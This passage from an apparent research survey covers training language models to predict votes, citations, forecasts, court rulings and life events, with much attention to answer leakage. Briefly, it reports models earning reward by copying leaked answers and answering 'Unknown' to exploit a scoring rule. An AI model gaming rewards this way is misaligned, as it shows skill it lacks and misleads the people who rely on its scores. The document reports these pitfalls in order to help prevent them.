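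A judge trained on citations also learns the average preference of many researchers. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of research proposals. Some had opposite preferences on the same pair. Learning an average limits how useful the judge is as an adviser to any one researcher, though it is not a problem for predicting citations.

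### Models trained on votes

In the early 2020s, developers of language models used votes as a source of training data for some of the early preference models, which score how much people are likely to prefer one text to another. They took pairs of answers to the same question on Stack Exchange, or pairs of comments under the same Reddit post, and treated the one with more votes as better. Two answers to the same question are already matched on topic and, for the most part, on audience. However, earlier answers have longer to collect votes, so one Reddit dataset includes only pairs in which the later comment got more votes.

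Developers now rely mainly on comparisons by recruited annotators and on judgments by other language models. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. Tong and colleagues argue for returning to community feedback where no such check exists, because human comparisons are expensive and a few annotators may not represent a community.

Training a model to predict votes can be cheap. *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time to Find the Best* (Corbitt, 2024) describes a language model trained to predict the scores of about 114,000 stories on Hacker News, a technology forum. Corbitt replaced the model's last layer, which normally gives a probability for each possible next word, with one that outputs a single number, the predicted score. Despite the title, he used ordinary regression on individual scores, without pairs or reinforcement learning. Training took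 an hour and a half and cost about four dollars.

The typical error was 1.11 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 3, so a story with a predicted score of 30 might easily get 10 or 90. Whether this is good depends on how much the scores vary. The model would account for 27% of the variation if the standard deviation of the scores on the same scale were 1.3, and 52% if it were 1.6. The model also overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones. Any model of a partly random outcome will show this pattern when stories are grouped by their actual scores, because the highest-scoring stories usually had some good luck that can't be predicted from their text.

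The inputs included the author and date as well as the text. When kcorbitt (2024) announced the project on Hacker News in *Using reinforcement learning and $4.80 of GPU time to find the best*, one reader advised him to leave both out, since the model would "use the easiest discriminator it can". This was good advice for measuring the quality of the writing, but someone who only wants to predict votes should probably keep the author. The date is also a problem because the data showed a jump in 2016 that Corbitt could not explain. One reader suspected that older stories with few votes were missing. A model given the date can learn such a quirk of the collection, but training on pairs of stories from the same month would remove most of the effect.

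### Causes of votes

A feature that predicts votes may not cause them. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tried to separate prediction from causation using 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities in 2020. They compared posts that scored in the top quarter of their community for the month with posts from the same community and day that scored in the bottom half. They also adjusted for the author's account age, recent activity and earlier scores, then estimated the effects of over a hundred language features.

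They report each effect below as an odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature. Suppose a post has a 25% chance of a high score, or odds of 1 to 3. An odds ratio of 1.43 raises that chance to about 32%, and one of .71 lowers it to about 19%.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio for a high score |
|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion, as opposed to asking for specific help | 1.43 |
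| Easy to read | 1.40 |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | .97 |
| Toxicity | .95 |
| Conjunctions | .92 |
| Share of sentences that are questions | .71 |

These are causal effects only if nothing else influences both the language of a post and its votes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. The largest effect partly reflects the purpose of a post, because someone who asks for help with a broken laptop can't turn the request into a broad discussion without asking for something else. The features they list also don't include the post's length. If longer posts contain more conjunctions or are harder to read, some of the effects of those features may be effects of length.

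The study still goes further than a simple correlation because it accounts for an author's popularity, so her habits don't look like causes of popularity just because she is popular. It also shows that the choice of label matters. Adverbs were associated with slightly higher odds of a high score but slightly lower odds of an award, which readers had to pay for.

*Should you write longer comments?*, a smaller analysis of LessWrong comments by a user called cleonid, found that average up-votes rose almost in proportion to length for two well-known writers, Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the previous month's top ten contributors, they rose only slightly, and for quite a few users longer comments got lower ratings. Down-votes also rose with length for most people. For most users, length accounted for at most 20% of the variation in ratings. At 20%, the correlation would be about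 .45, and by the bell-curve formula a length-only baseline would pick the higher-rated of two comments by the same person about 65% of the time.

Another user replotted the two well-known writers' comments and found that length clearly benefited Alexander but only modestly benefited Yudkowsky. So even for these two, the size of the effect depends on how the analyst draws the curve.

Commenters pointed out that combining comments from several authors can be misleading. If one writer is brilliant and long-winded and another is dull and brief, longer comments will get more votes overall, even if readers prefer each writer's shorter ones. cleonid replied that this had not happened among the ten contributors, since each one's comments of over 1,000 characters had a higher average rating than their shorter ones.

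That answers the objection about combining authors, but an author's longer comments may also be better, and pairing comments by the same author would not solve this. One commenter proposed an experiment that would, in which one group of readers rates a long version of a comment and another group rates a short version.

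## Taking outcomes from news and other published text without letting the answer in

Websites and databases keep counts of votes and citations, but many other outcomes are recorded only in text. A newspaper reports who won an election, a court publishes its ruling, and a psychology paper gives the result of an experiment. A developer can use a language model to extract these outcomes as labels, which covers far more subjects than any platform's records. The main risk is leakage, meaning that the model's input, training data or memory contains information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. The input often comes from the same document as the label, and the document's author usually knew the outcome when writing it.

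### Turning news articles into questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted to train language models to forecast events. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have too few questions for this, and most can only be answered yes or no. A model that guesses on such a question is right half the time, so training often rewards bad reasoning. The researchers therefore made questions with short answers, usually a name or a place, from 248,321 articles that five news outlets had published between June 2023 and April 2025:

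1. One language model, DeepSeek v3, reads an article and writes up to three questions about events in it. Each has some background, a rule for deciding the answer, a date by which the answer should be known, and the answer itself, copied from the article.
2. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejects questions that look backwards or that the article doesn't clearly answer. It then keeps the best remaining question from each article.
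3. The second model checks whether the question, background or rule gives the answer away, and replaces any revealing details with general words.
4. A text search discards questions that still contain their answer.

One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The only background given is that parliament is due to vote. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, comes from a *Guardian* live blog.

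| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| Article clearly settles the answer | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer removed from the wording | 150,500 |
| Numerical answers dropped | 62,279 |
| Answer known only after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the questions that reached the third step contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade it. Chandak and colleagues tested the effect by training the same eight-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions without the leaked answers made it better. Training on only 10,000 questions with all the filters applied produced even better forecasts. This is probably because a model can earn rewards on leaky questions by copying the answer, which gives it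 no practice at forecasting.

For each question, the model gives an answer and the probability q that it is right. Its score is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. But that maximum is only p², which is tiny for hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores .01 on average. When the researchers trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They then added a full point for every right answer, which raises the expected score of a 10% guess to .11 without changing the best value of q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

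The final test had 302 questions, drawn from five other news outlets, about events from May to August 2025, after the base model's release. The trained model's probability scores were better than those of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about fifteen times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than a 235-billion-parameter model from its own family, but less accurate than some other large models of the time. All the models could read passages from news articles up to a month before each answer was due, which raised accuracy by 9% to 18%.

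News outlets sometimes report an event late, so a question can ask for a "prediction" of something that earlier articles had reported. For the test questions, a model with web search looked for the earliest date on which the answer was known. This was too expensive to do for the training questions, so some of those probably still have the problem.

### Writing questions before the answer exists

The safest way to keep the answer out of a question is to write the question before the outcome is known. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch did this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, language models with web search wrote 14,073 questions about events due between 15 October and 31 December. Other models rejected questions that were ambiguous, hard to check or poor tests of forecasting,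 and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. In January 2026, three copies of one model looked up each answer, and another model settled their disagreements.

An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that three had no valid answer and that the automatic system had made four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions are sound and about 95% of the recorded answers are correct. Because the sample is small, the share of unsound questions could plausibly be from 1% to 8%, and the share of wrong answers from 2% to 10%. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. However, other experts who read 149 of the automatically generated questions judged 8% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so the 96% estimate may be slightly too high.

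An error rate of 5% is acceptable for most training purposes, and accepting it saves a lot of time. Checking one answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, or about 325 hours for the full set.

Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would score about .21. GPT-5 scored .149 and Gemini 3 Pro .134, which shows that their forecasts distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

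### Replaying past events

Writing questions in advance means waiting for the answers. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by replaying past events from Polymarket, a prediction market. A model forecasts each event on several dates and can search 18.8 million news articles, but only those dated up to the day of the forecast. The training set has 1,338 events that began and ended between June 2025 and February 2026, and the test set has 230 that began and ended between March and May 2026. Events that crossed the boundary between the two periods are in neither set.

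Searching the news improved the forecasts of all twelve models tested. Forecasts made with search got better as an event progressed, while those made without it stayed about the same. This is some evidence that the models were using the news and not just their memory, since a remembered outcome would help as much early in an event as later on.

No model did as well as the market's prices, which had a Brier score of .498, compared with .546 for the best model. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they are not comparable with FutureSearch's. The market's real lead may be larger, because the researchers dropped events where market prices implied that the eventual outcome was almost certain, and those were some of its best forecasts.

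*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used the same data to train GLM-4.5-Air. The model was released in July 2025 and the training forecasts all date from August 2025 or later, so it could not have already memorised the outcomes. Training lowered its Brier score on the 230 later events from .731 to .626; giving every outcome the same probability scores .771. The outcome it rated most likely happened in 50.5% of forecasts, up from 41.6%. Training on one period's outcomes therefore improved forecasts for the next period, but they were still much less accurate than the market's.

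Training for the citation judge divided each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. This project and Chandak's left out that step. Ye and colleagues prove that the division can distort probabilities. How much the rewards vary can depend on which outcome occurs, so the division gives some outcomes more weight in training than others.

### Labels from research papers

Research papers report outcomes too. In *Neural language representations predict outcomes of scientific research*, Bagrow, Berenberg and Bongard (2018) collected about 170,000 correlations from thirty years of leading social science journals and trained a neural network to predict each one using only the written descriptions of the two variables. For a random 20% of the findings, held out for testing, the predicted and reported values correlated at .82.

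To check whether the network had only memorized its training data, they compared it with a simple rule that predicts the average of all reported correlations involving either variable. The rule reached only .54, so the network had learned more than how strongly each variable tends to correlate with others. But a paper usually reports a table of correlations, and a random split puts part of that table in the training data and part in the test data. A network trained on the correlations between A and B and between B and C can often guess the one between A and C. The 149,374 different pairs involve only 21,736 variables, so the average variable appears in about 14 pairs. A split by paper or by year would have been a harder test.

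The labels also record what researchers reported, which is not always true. Later studies used a stricter label based on whether other researchers got the same result when they repeated the study. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) gathered 299 such attempts from psychology and behavioural economics for *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, and 42% of the attempts succeeded. They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. This is the same as pairwise accuracy for pairs with one success and one failure.

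A model given the sample size, the statistical results, the topic and facts about the authors predicted replication with an average AUC of .696. Adding the study's text raised it to .725. Descriptions of studies that replicated tended to be detailed and confident, while the others were vaguer and more positive in tone. When the researchers trained on articles from before 2012 and tested on newer ones, adding the text raised the AUC from .673 to .820.

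According to Herzenstein and colleagues, two critiques from 2023, by Crockett and colleagues and by Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, objected that earlier models of this kind relied on numerical summaries of the text that nobody could interpret. In response, Herzenstein's team also tested interpretable measures, such as how often certain kinds of words appear, but these raised the AUC only to .713.

The small amount of data is a more serious problem. Each random test set had about 60 studies, and the AUC varied between splits with a standard deviation of about .06, twice the average gain from adding the text. The researchers averaged over 10,000 splits, but all of these reuse the same 299 studies. The test on newer articles is more realistic but includes only 63. The evidence that wording helps predict replication is suggestive but not strong. Even if it does help, confident and detailed writing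 is a proxy for replicability, and the author of a weak study can write that way too.

### Questions that reveal what happened

News outlets report what happens much more often than what doesn't, so questions written from news lean towards "yes". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example from a dataset that Dai and colleagues built from daily news. The question is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, and nobody would ask that unless a body had been found there.

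Dai and colleagues had tried to balance their data by adding altered questions with the opposite answer, but this didn't solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers were right on over 80% of the yes-or-no questions. They also estimate, by subjective judgment, that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

Questions written in advance resolve to "yes" much less often. Only 29% of FutureSearch's events happened, and *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that only 15% of its 500 questions from prediction platforms resolved to "yes". A model that learned from news that specific events usually happen would do badly on either set.

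Asking for a name instead of a yes or no reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of Chandak's examples asks which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. The name is still hard to guess, but a model can infer from the question that the purchase will happen, which a real forecaster would not know.

The date of a test can also give answers away. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a test in 2025 includes only questions with known answers, the answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. They propose including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

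### Court judgments written after the decision

In 2016, Aletras and colleagues tried to predict from the text of judgments whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Many similar studies followed, and their input usually includes the Court's own statement of the facts. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (2024) points out that these statements, though they look like neutral accounts of what happened before the case, are typically not final until the outcome is known.

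The outcome of a case can affect which facts the European Court of Human Rights includes in its statement. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) explains that the Court may emphasise the national authorities' failures when it decides against a state, and their efforts when it decides for the state. A model can learn to recognise this difference in emphasis, but a lawyer who wants a prediction before the hearing doesn't have the Court's statement yet.

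*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 did, and their models were much less accurate than those in the other papers. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019), which tried to test models on a realistic set of Strasbourg judgments, reports an average accuracy of about 69% and concludes that the Court could not rely on them for its rulings.

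Medvedeva and colleagues found in 2021 that their models did worse with documents written before the judgment than with summaries of the judgment itself. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, note that leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the earlier documents can also lack facts that came out later and influenced the decision.

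Watson and colleagues studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal. Their models received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, written by a language model told to leave out the outcome. Human experts still found language that revealed the outcome in 26% of the test claims, and the models were more accurate on those claims.

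The researchers then had a language model check the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their prediction models used as features. The language model marked 200 as likely giveaways, including "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". A model using only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the full summaries. But when the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained on the rest, accuracy hardly fell. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments contain useful information besides the giveaways.

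They may be right, but the remaining 4,800 phrases could include many more that reveal the outcome. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model's sorting only 53% of the time, and a PhD candidate agreed 67%. Deleting phrases also can't undo a judge's choice of which facts to mention. A convincing test would need documents written before the decision, which are rarely available in Britain.

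### Inputs with the wrong date

A developer who gives a model old news has to know when each article really appeared. Paleka and colleagues show that search engines' date filters are unreliable. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even correctly dated results can leak information, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently shows the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

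Many researchers therefore use Common Crawl News, a public archive that records when its program downloaded each article. *The Corroboration Illusion* uses only the download date, because the articles' stated dates range from 1995 to 2029. Forecast-Dojo uses the stated date when there is one and the download date otherwise. This makes more articles available on the day they came out, but an editor may have added later news to a page without changing its date. The download date is safer because the archived text cannot contain anything newer.

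Numerical features need dates too. In *Can machine learning algorithms predict publication outcomes?*, Koneru, Wei and colleagues tried to predict which COVID-19 preprints from 2020 would appear in a journal within a year. They left out citation counts, because publication can bring citations, but included downloads and tweets from the first month. They mention that early in the pandemic the median time from submission to acceptance was six days. Journals had therefore probably accepted some of these papers within that first month, and news of the acceptance could have increased downloads.

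### Models that remember the outcome

Limiting the input to text from before the outcome doesn't help if the model read about the outcome during its original training. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 215,928 pairs of papers and related items such as software, asking which item in each pair had more impact. Some pairs contain a paper that won its author a Nobel Prize and another paper by the same scientist. Models without special training were right on 74% of these and on 61% of pairs in which one paper had won a best paper award. Training on similar pairs raised the figures to 90% and 75%.

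Zhu and colleagues admit that the models may simply recognise prize-winning and highly cited papers. They argue that memory can't be the main factor because training would then have added little, but training can also teach a model to use what it remembers. They also found that the models predicted citations about as accurately for papers from 2001 as for papers from 2020. But all of these papers appeared years before the models did, so the models could have read about any of them. Only papers newer than the model can settle the question, so the developers of the citation judge tested it on papers published after its starting model's release.

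Telling a model to ignore information from after a certain date doesn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably separate what is too recent from the rest of their knowledge. A model's training data may also include text from after the cutoff its developer states. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. This could have been a guess, because October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. Still, a model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

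A faint memory of an outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model would forecast an event at 40% without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens. Its Brier score is (1 − .4)² = .36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to (1 − .7)² = .09, a quarter of the original error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes w(2 − w) of the error, which is 51% even when w is only .3.

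The usual way to check whether a model has memorised answers is to compare its accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison with five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. The models' knowledge was more up to date for those questions, which is a legitimate advantage but produces the same difference in accuracy as leakage.

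They suggest two better methods. One is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, because knowledge goes out of date gradually while memory of outcomes stops at once. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. On leading models, these methods found one clear sign of leakage. They found no significant leakage in five models that had looked better before their cutoffs. The methods can miss small leaks and depend on assumptions about how knowledge goes out of date.

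### Near-duplicates in a random split

Leakage can also come from how a developer splits the data. The blog post *Social Media Success Prediction* describes a model that predicts from a title alone whether a story will reach 100 points on Hacker News. With a random split, the AUC was .714, meaning the model had a 71.4% chance of scoring a story that reached 100 points higher than one that didn't. When the training data came from 2022 to early 2024 and the test data from late 2024 onwards, the AUC fell to .693.

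When something newsworthy happens, several people submit stories with nearly the same title. A random split puts some of these in the training data and some in the test data, so the model can predict a test story's outcome from that of a similar title it was trained on. A fall of .021 is small, and newer stories may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as unfamiliar topics. But the best weight for the model that compares titles by meaning also fell, from .35 to .10, which supports the explanation that similar titles had helped the predictions.

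A temporal split doesn't correct a biased collection. In the test data, 62% of the tenth of stories that the model scored highest reached 100 points, which is 1.9 times the rate for stories picked at random, according to the post. So about a third of all test stories reached 100 points, surely a far higher share than on the real site. The model may be less useful for picking out good stories among the many that get almost no votes.

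### A checklist against leakage

- **Date every input.** Record when a forecaster could first have read each document or counted each download, and remove anything later than the prediction date. For a document that someone wrote after the outcome, such as a judgment, look for an earlier source.
- **Split by time.** Train on earlier items and test on later ones. Keep all the questions about one event, and all the findings from one paper, on the same side of the split.
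- **Test on items later than the model's training data.** Use outcomes that became known after the model's release. If there are too few, report them separately from the older ones.
- **Remove near-duplicates.** An exact text search misses reworded headlines, so compare items by meaning as well, and read some of the closest matches between the training and test data.
- **Check what a predictor scores from the question's wording alone.** Train a simple word-counting model on the questions without any news, much as a length-only baseline uses only length. If 85% of the answers are "no", it should be compared with the 85% that always saying "no" would score. A result well above that may have an innocent explanation, since some kinds of events really are more common than others, but a developer should read the questions it gets right before trusting any other result on the same data.

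## How well text and life records predict what happens to people

Population registers and long-running surveys record births, jobs, marriages and deaths for millions of people. The records come as tables, so researchers usually turn them into text before using a language model to predict what happens to someone next.

### Writing a life as text

Even a simple life is hard to record in a conventional table, which has one row for each person and one column for each variable. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, give the example of James, who lives with his parents in Amsterdam until he is 19, then alone in Leeuwarden for a few months, then back in Amsterdam with Lisa. Three sentences can describe this, but a table would need columns for every move and every housemate, and it has no obvious place for Lisa's own history.

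The researchers wrote a program that turns the Dutch population registry, a collection of government files on addresses, work, education and family, into "books of life", each about three pages of plain text about one person. The program produced over 100 million books for 4 million people, or about 25 versions per person. The books contain only what the authorities record, so they leave out illegal behaviour and, more importantly for predicting births, what people feel and want.

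In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues trained a language model, Cruijff, on books about 6 million people to predict who would have children. Cruijff was more accurate than a simple demographic benchmark. Its predictions improved when the researchers added to each book the prediction of a tree-based model, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about the original tables. The tree-based prediction therefore contained useful information that was missing from the books or that Cruijff had not learned from them.

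### Predicting the next event

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a much smaller dataset, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. They wrote out the lives of 65,606 people as lists of events, each with the person's age and the year. They used twenty kinds of event, such as a marriage, a diagnosis or a new job. They trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on four fifths of the people's records and tested it on the rest. In the main test, the model receives a person's events up to some point and predicts what kind of event comes next and at what age.

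| Model | Right kind of event | Right kind and right age | Average timing error when the kind is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost, a tree-based model | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |
| Neural network trained only on these lives | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

The network in the last row is a transformer, the same general type as a language model, but it had not learned from any other text. Its poor results suggest that much of LifeSentence's advantage comes from what the language model had already learned about jobs, schools and illnesses.

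LifeSentence beat XGBoost by only 3.4 percentage points at predicting the kind of event. Its lead was much larger on timing, where it scored 35.3%, about 2.4 times XGBoost's figure. (The threefold improvement claimed in the abstract holds only against weaker models.) Some of the dates are easy to predict, however. The researchers assigned a retirement at 67 to everyone who had no earlier one on file, and the next event after starting military service is almost always ending it. The test also assumes that another event will happen. All the models had these advantages, so they don't explain LifeSentence's lead, but they make 35.3% less impressive as a measure of foresight.

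Information may also leak from the training data into the test data, because the survey covers whole households but the researchers split the data by person. A wife's marriage and births can be in the training data while her husband's are in the test data. The model isn't told who is married to whom, so the effect is probably small.

Careers suit this method because language models already represent the meanings of job titles. An earlier model, CAREER, was trained on a large collection of résumés and then on a representative survey of workers. Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024), in *LABOR-LLM*, replaced the résumé stage with existing language models. They rewrote the survey records to look like résumés and trained the models to continue them word by word. The trained models calculate the probability of each possible next job from the probability of the words in its title. Their predictions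 were better than those of CAREER and every other earlier model. Adding careers from a different population allowed small language models to outperform larger ones, so for this task additional relevant data improved predictions more than a larger model did.

### The Dutch birth challenge

In all these studies, the researchers tested their own model against baselines they had chosen. A competition is a fairer test because every team wants its own method to win. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of one in the Netherlands. Teams received data up to 2020 on residents aged 18 to 45 and predicted who would have a new child, by birth or adoption, from 2021 to 2023. For a household survey with outcomes for 1,382 people, 147 researchers submitted 69 models. For government registers covering about 6 million people, 45 researchers submitted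 11 models.

Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those years, so a model that says "no" for everyone is right 85% of the time and useless. The organisers therefore used a score called F1, which combines precision and recall:

precision = the share of people predicted to have a child who had one

recall = the share of people who had a child for whom the model predicted one

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

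F1 is 1 for perfect predictions and is low if either precision or recall is low. The table shows what the best scores would mean for 1,000 people.

| Out of 1,000 people | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Had a child | 150 | 220 |
| Had a child, and the model predicted it | 96 | 145 |
| Had no child, but the model predicted one | 79 | 14 |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
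| F1 | .59 | .76 |

Both winners were tree-based models. A language model trained on lives written as text and a transformer trained on lives written in a symbolic code each scored .57 on the registers. Writing the registers out as text therefore produced competitive predictions, but they were no better than those from a well-made table.

The best register model's F1 was three times that of a logistic regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children, which scored .19. This comparison overstates the register model's advantage. Predicting a child for everyone would score .26, with 15% precision and 100% recall. The regression scored lower because it predicted a child only when the estimated probability was at least one half, while several teams chose the cut-off that maximized their F1.

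The survey had a more demanding baseline because it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model using only those answers scored .64, and just 38% of the submitted models beat it. When the organisers retrained two strong models without those answers, both did much worse.

The scores of .59 and .76 are not directly comparable, since F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and 22% of the survey sample had a child. Part of this difference came from selective labels, because many people had left the survey. When the organisers looked up the missing outcomes in the registers, the share with a new child in the training data fell to 15%. After they matched the test data to the registers too, the best survey model scored .63, still no worse than the best register model, which was trained on about 4 million people.

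### How much of a birth is luck

Sivak's team also estimated a noise ceiling for the challenge. They couldn't rerun the same three years, so they simulated them, starting with the ages, partnerships and intentions of real respondents. Using figures from medical research, they gave each couple who wanted a child a monthly chance of conceiving and a risk of losing the pregnancy. Some couples who didn't want a child had one because their contraception failed. The team then trained a simple model on the simulated births. The model had all the information that mattered in the simulation except luck, so only luck could explain its errors.

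Luck matters because the period is short. A birth within three years requires a conception in roughly the first 27 months. If a couple has a 15% chance of conceiving each month, their chance of conceiving in time is 1 − .85²⁷, or about 99%. If the monthly chance is 5%, their chance of conceiving in time is only 75%, and no one could tell from anything known at the start which quarter of these couples will not.

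The highest possible F1 depends on what share of births result from contraceptive failure. If 1% do, it is about .96 for the registers and .94 for the survey. If 17% do, which is the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, it is .88 for the registers and .86 for the survey.

The best register model scores .59, far below the ceiling under any of these assumptions. The best survey model may already be close to its ceiling if contraceptive failure is common. It scored .76 on test data from only 395 people, and the 95% confidence interval of .68 to .83 overlaps the interval for the lowest survey ceiling, .81 to .92.

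The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one. The simulation leaves out separations, new partners, changes of mind and births to single people, most of which a forecaster in 2020 could not have foreseen. Some of what it treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between women of the same age, might be predictable from medical records, but this seems unlikely to outweigh the effect of the missing events.

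### Hundreds of other outcomes

The Dutch competition had an American predecessor, the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. Hundreds of researchers used survey data on children from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes for the children and their families at age 15. No entry was very accurate, and the best were only modestly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

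Six outcomes are too few to show whether life in general is hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, therefore used the same survey to predict 484, from school suspensions to whether a home was dark inside. They had over 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Their measure of accuracy was

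R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always predicting the average).

An R² of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median R² across the 484 outcomes was .03, which is a correlation of about .17. By the bell-curve formula, a model with that correlation would pick which of two people had the higher outcome about 56% of the time. For 31% of the outcomes, R² was zero or negative.

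Complex models also predicted only slightly better than simple ones. For each outcome, the researchers compared their best procedure with a regression on a single variable. The median gain in R² was .01 across all outcomes and .06 among the most predictable tenth. The gain was larger for height at 15, where R² was .62 for the complex procedure and .33 for a regression on the child's sex, but the regression matched the complex procedure once the researchers added height at age 9.

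These results come from only 2,121 families because the researchers have kept the other half of the sample for a final check. With so few families and so many variables, models have difficulty separating real patterns from chance ones. Some of the 484 outcomes may be more predictable than they appear here.

### Essays and social class

People's writing about themselves can contain information that no register records. Members of a British cohort born in 1958 wrote short essays at age 11 about the lives they imagined having at 25. Tobias Wolfram and colleagues used these essays to predict the children's cognitive test scores and later education about as accurately as teachers' assessments did. In *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, Pennebaker and colleagues (2014) studied the application essays of about 26,000 students at an American university. Grades tended to be higher for students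 who used more articles and prepositions, and lower for those who used more pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

Such predictions may work partly through social class. Alvero and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, analysed the essays in 60,000 applications to the University of California. Family income was more closely related to the content of the essays than to scores on the SAT, an American admissions test.

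A model can predict outcomes accurately by detecting social class, without measuring ability. Suppose a country has 1,000 richer pupils and 1,000 poorer ones, and the two groups are equally able on average. Because university is expensive, 60% of the richer pupils go but only 20% of the poorer ones do. A model learns to recognise richer pupils from their essays, perhaps because they mention skiing holidays, and predicts university for all of them and for nobody else. It is right about 600 richer pupils and 800 poorer ones, or 70% of the total, compared with 60% for predicting "no" every time. Its AUC is .71, counting ties as half. Its predictions have nothing to do with ability, and it cannot distinguish between two pupils from the same group.

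Measuring accuracy separately within each income group would reveal this model's flaw, because its AUC would fall to .50 in both. Real cases are harder to interpret. Richer parents can pay for better teaching, so their children may write and reason better by the time they apply, and a model can respond to both that skill and mentions of skiing. When essays predict grades and also correlate with income, the predictions could come from either. The correlation is a good reason to check accuracy within income groups, but it doesn't prove that the predictions depend on class.

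Life records raise the same problem. When LifeSentence fills in people's incomes from their life events, it reproduces the fall in women's incomes after a birth and the continued rise in men's. The prediction is realistic, but a mother's lower income is not evidence that she is less able. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the income gap between men and women in the model's output could come from the German data or from stereotypes in the language model's earlier training text.

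### Startups that describe themselves

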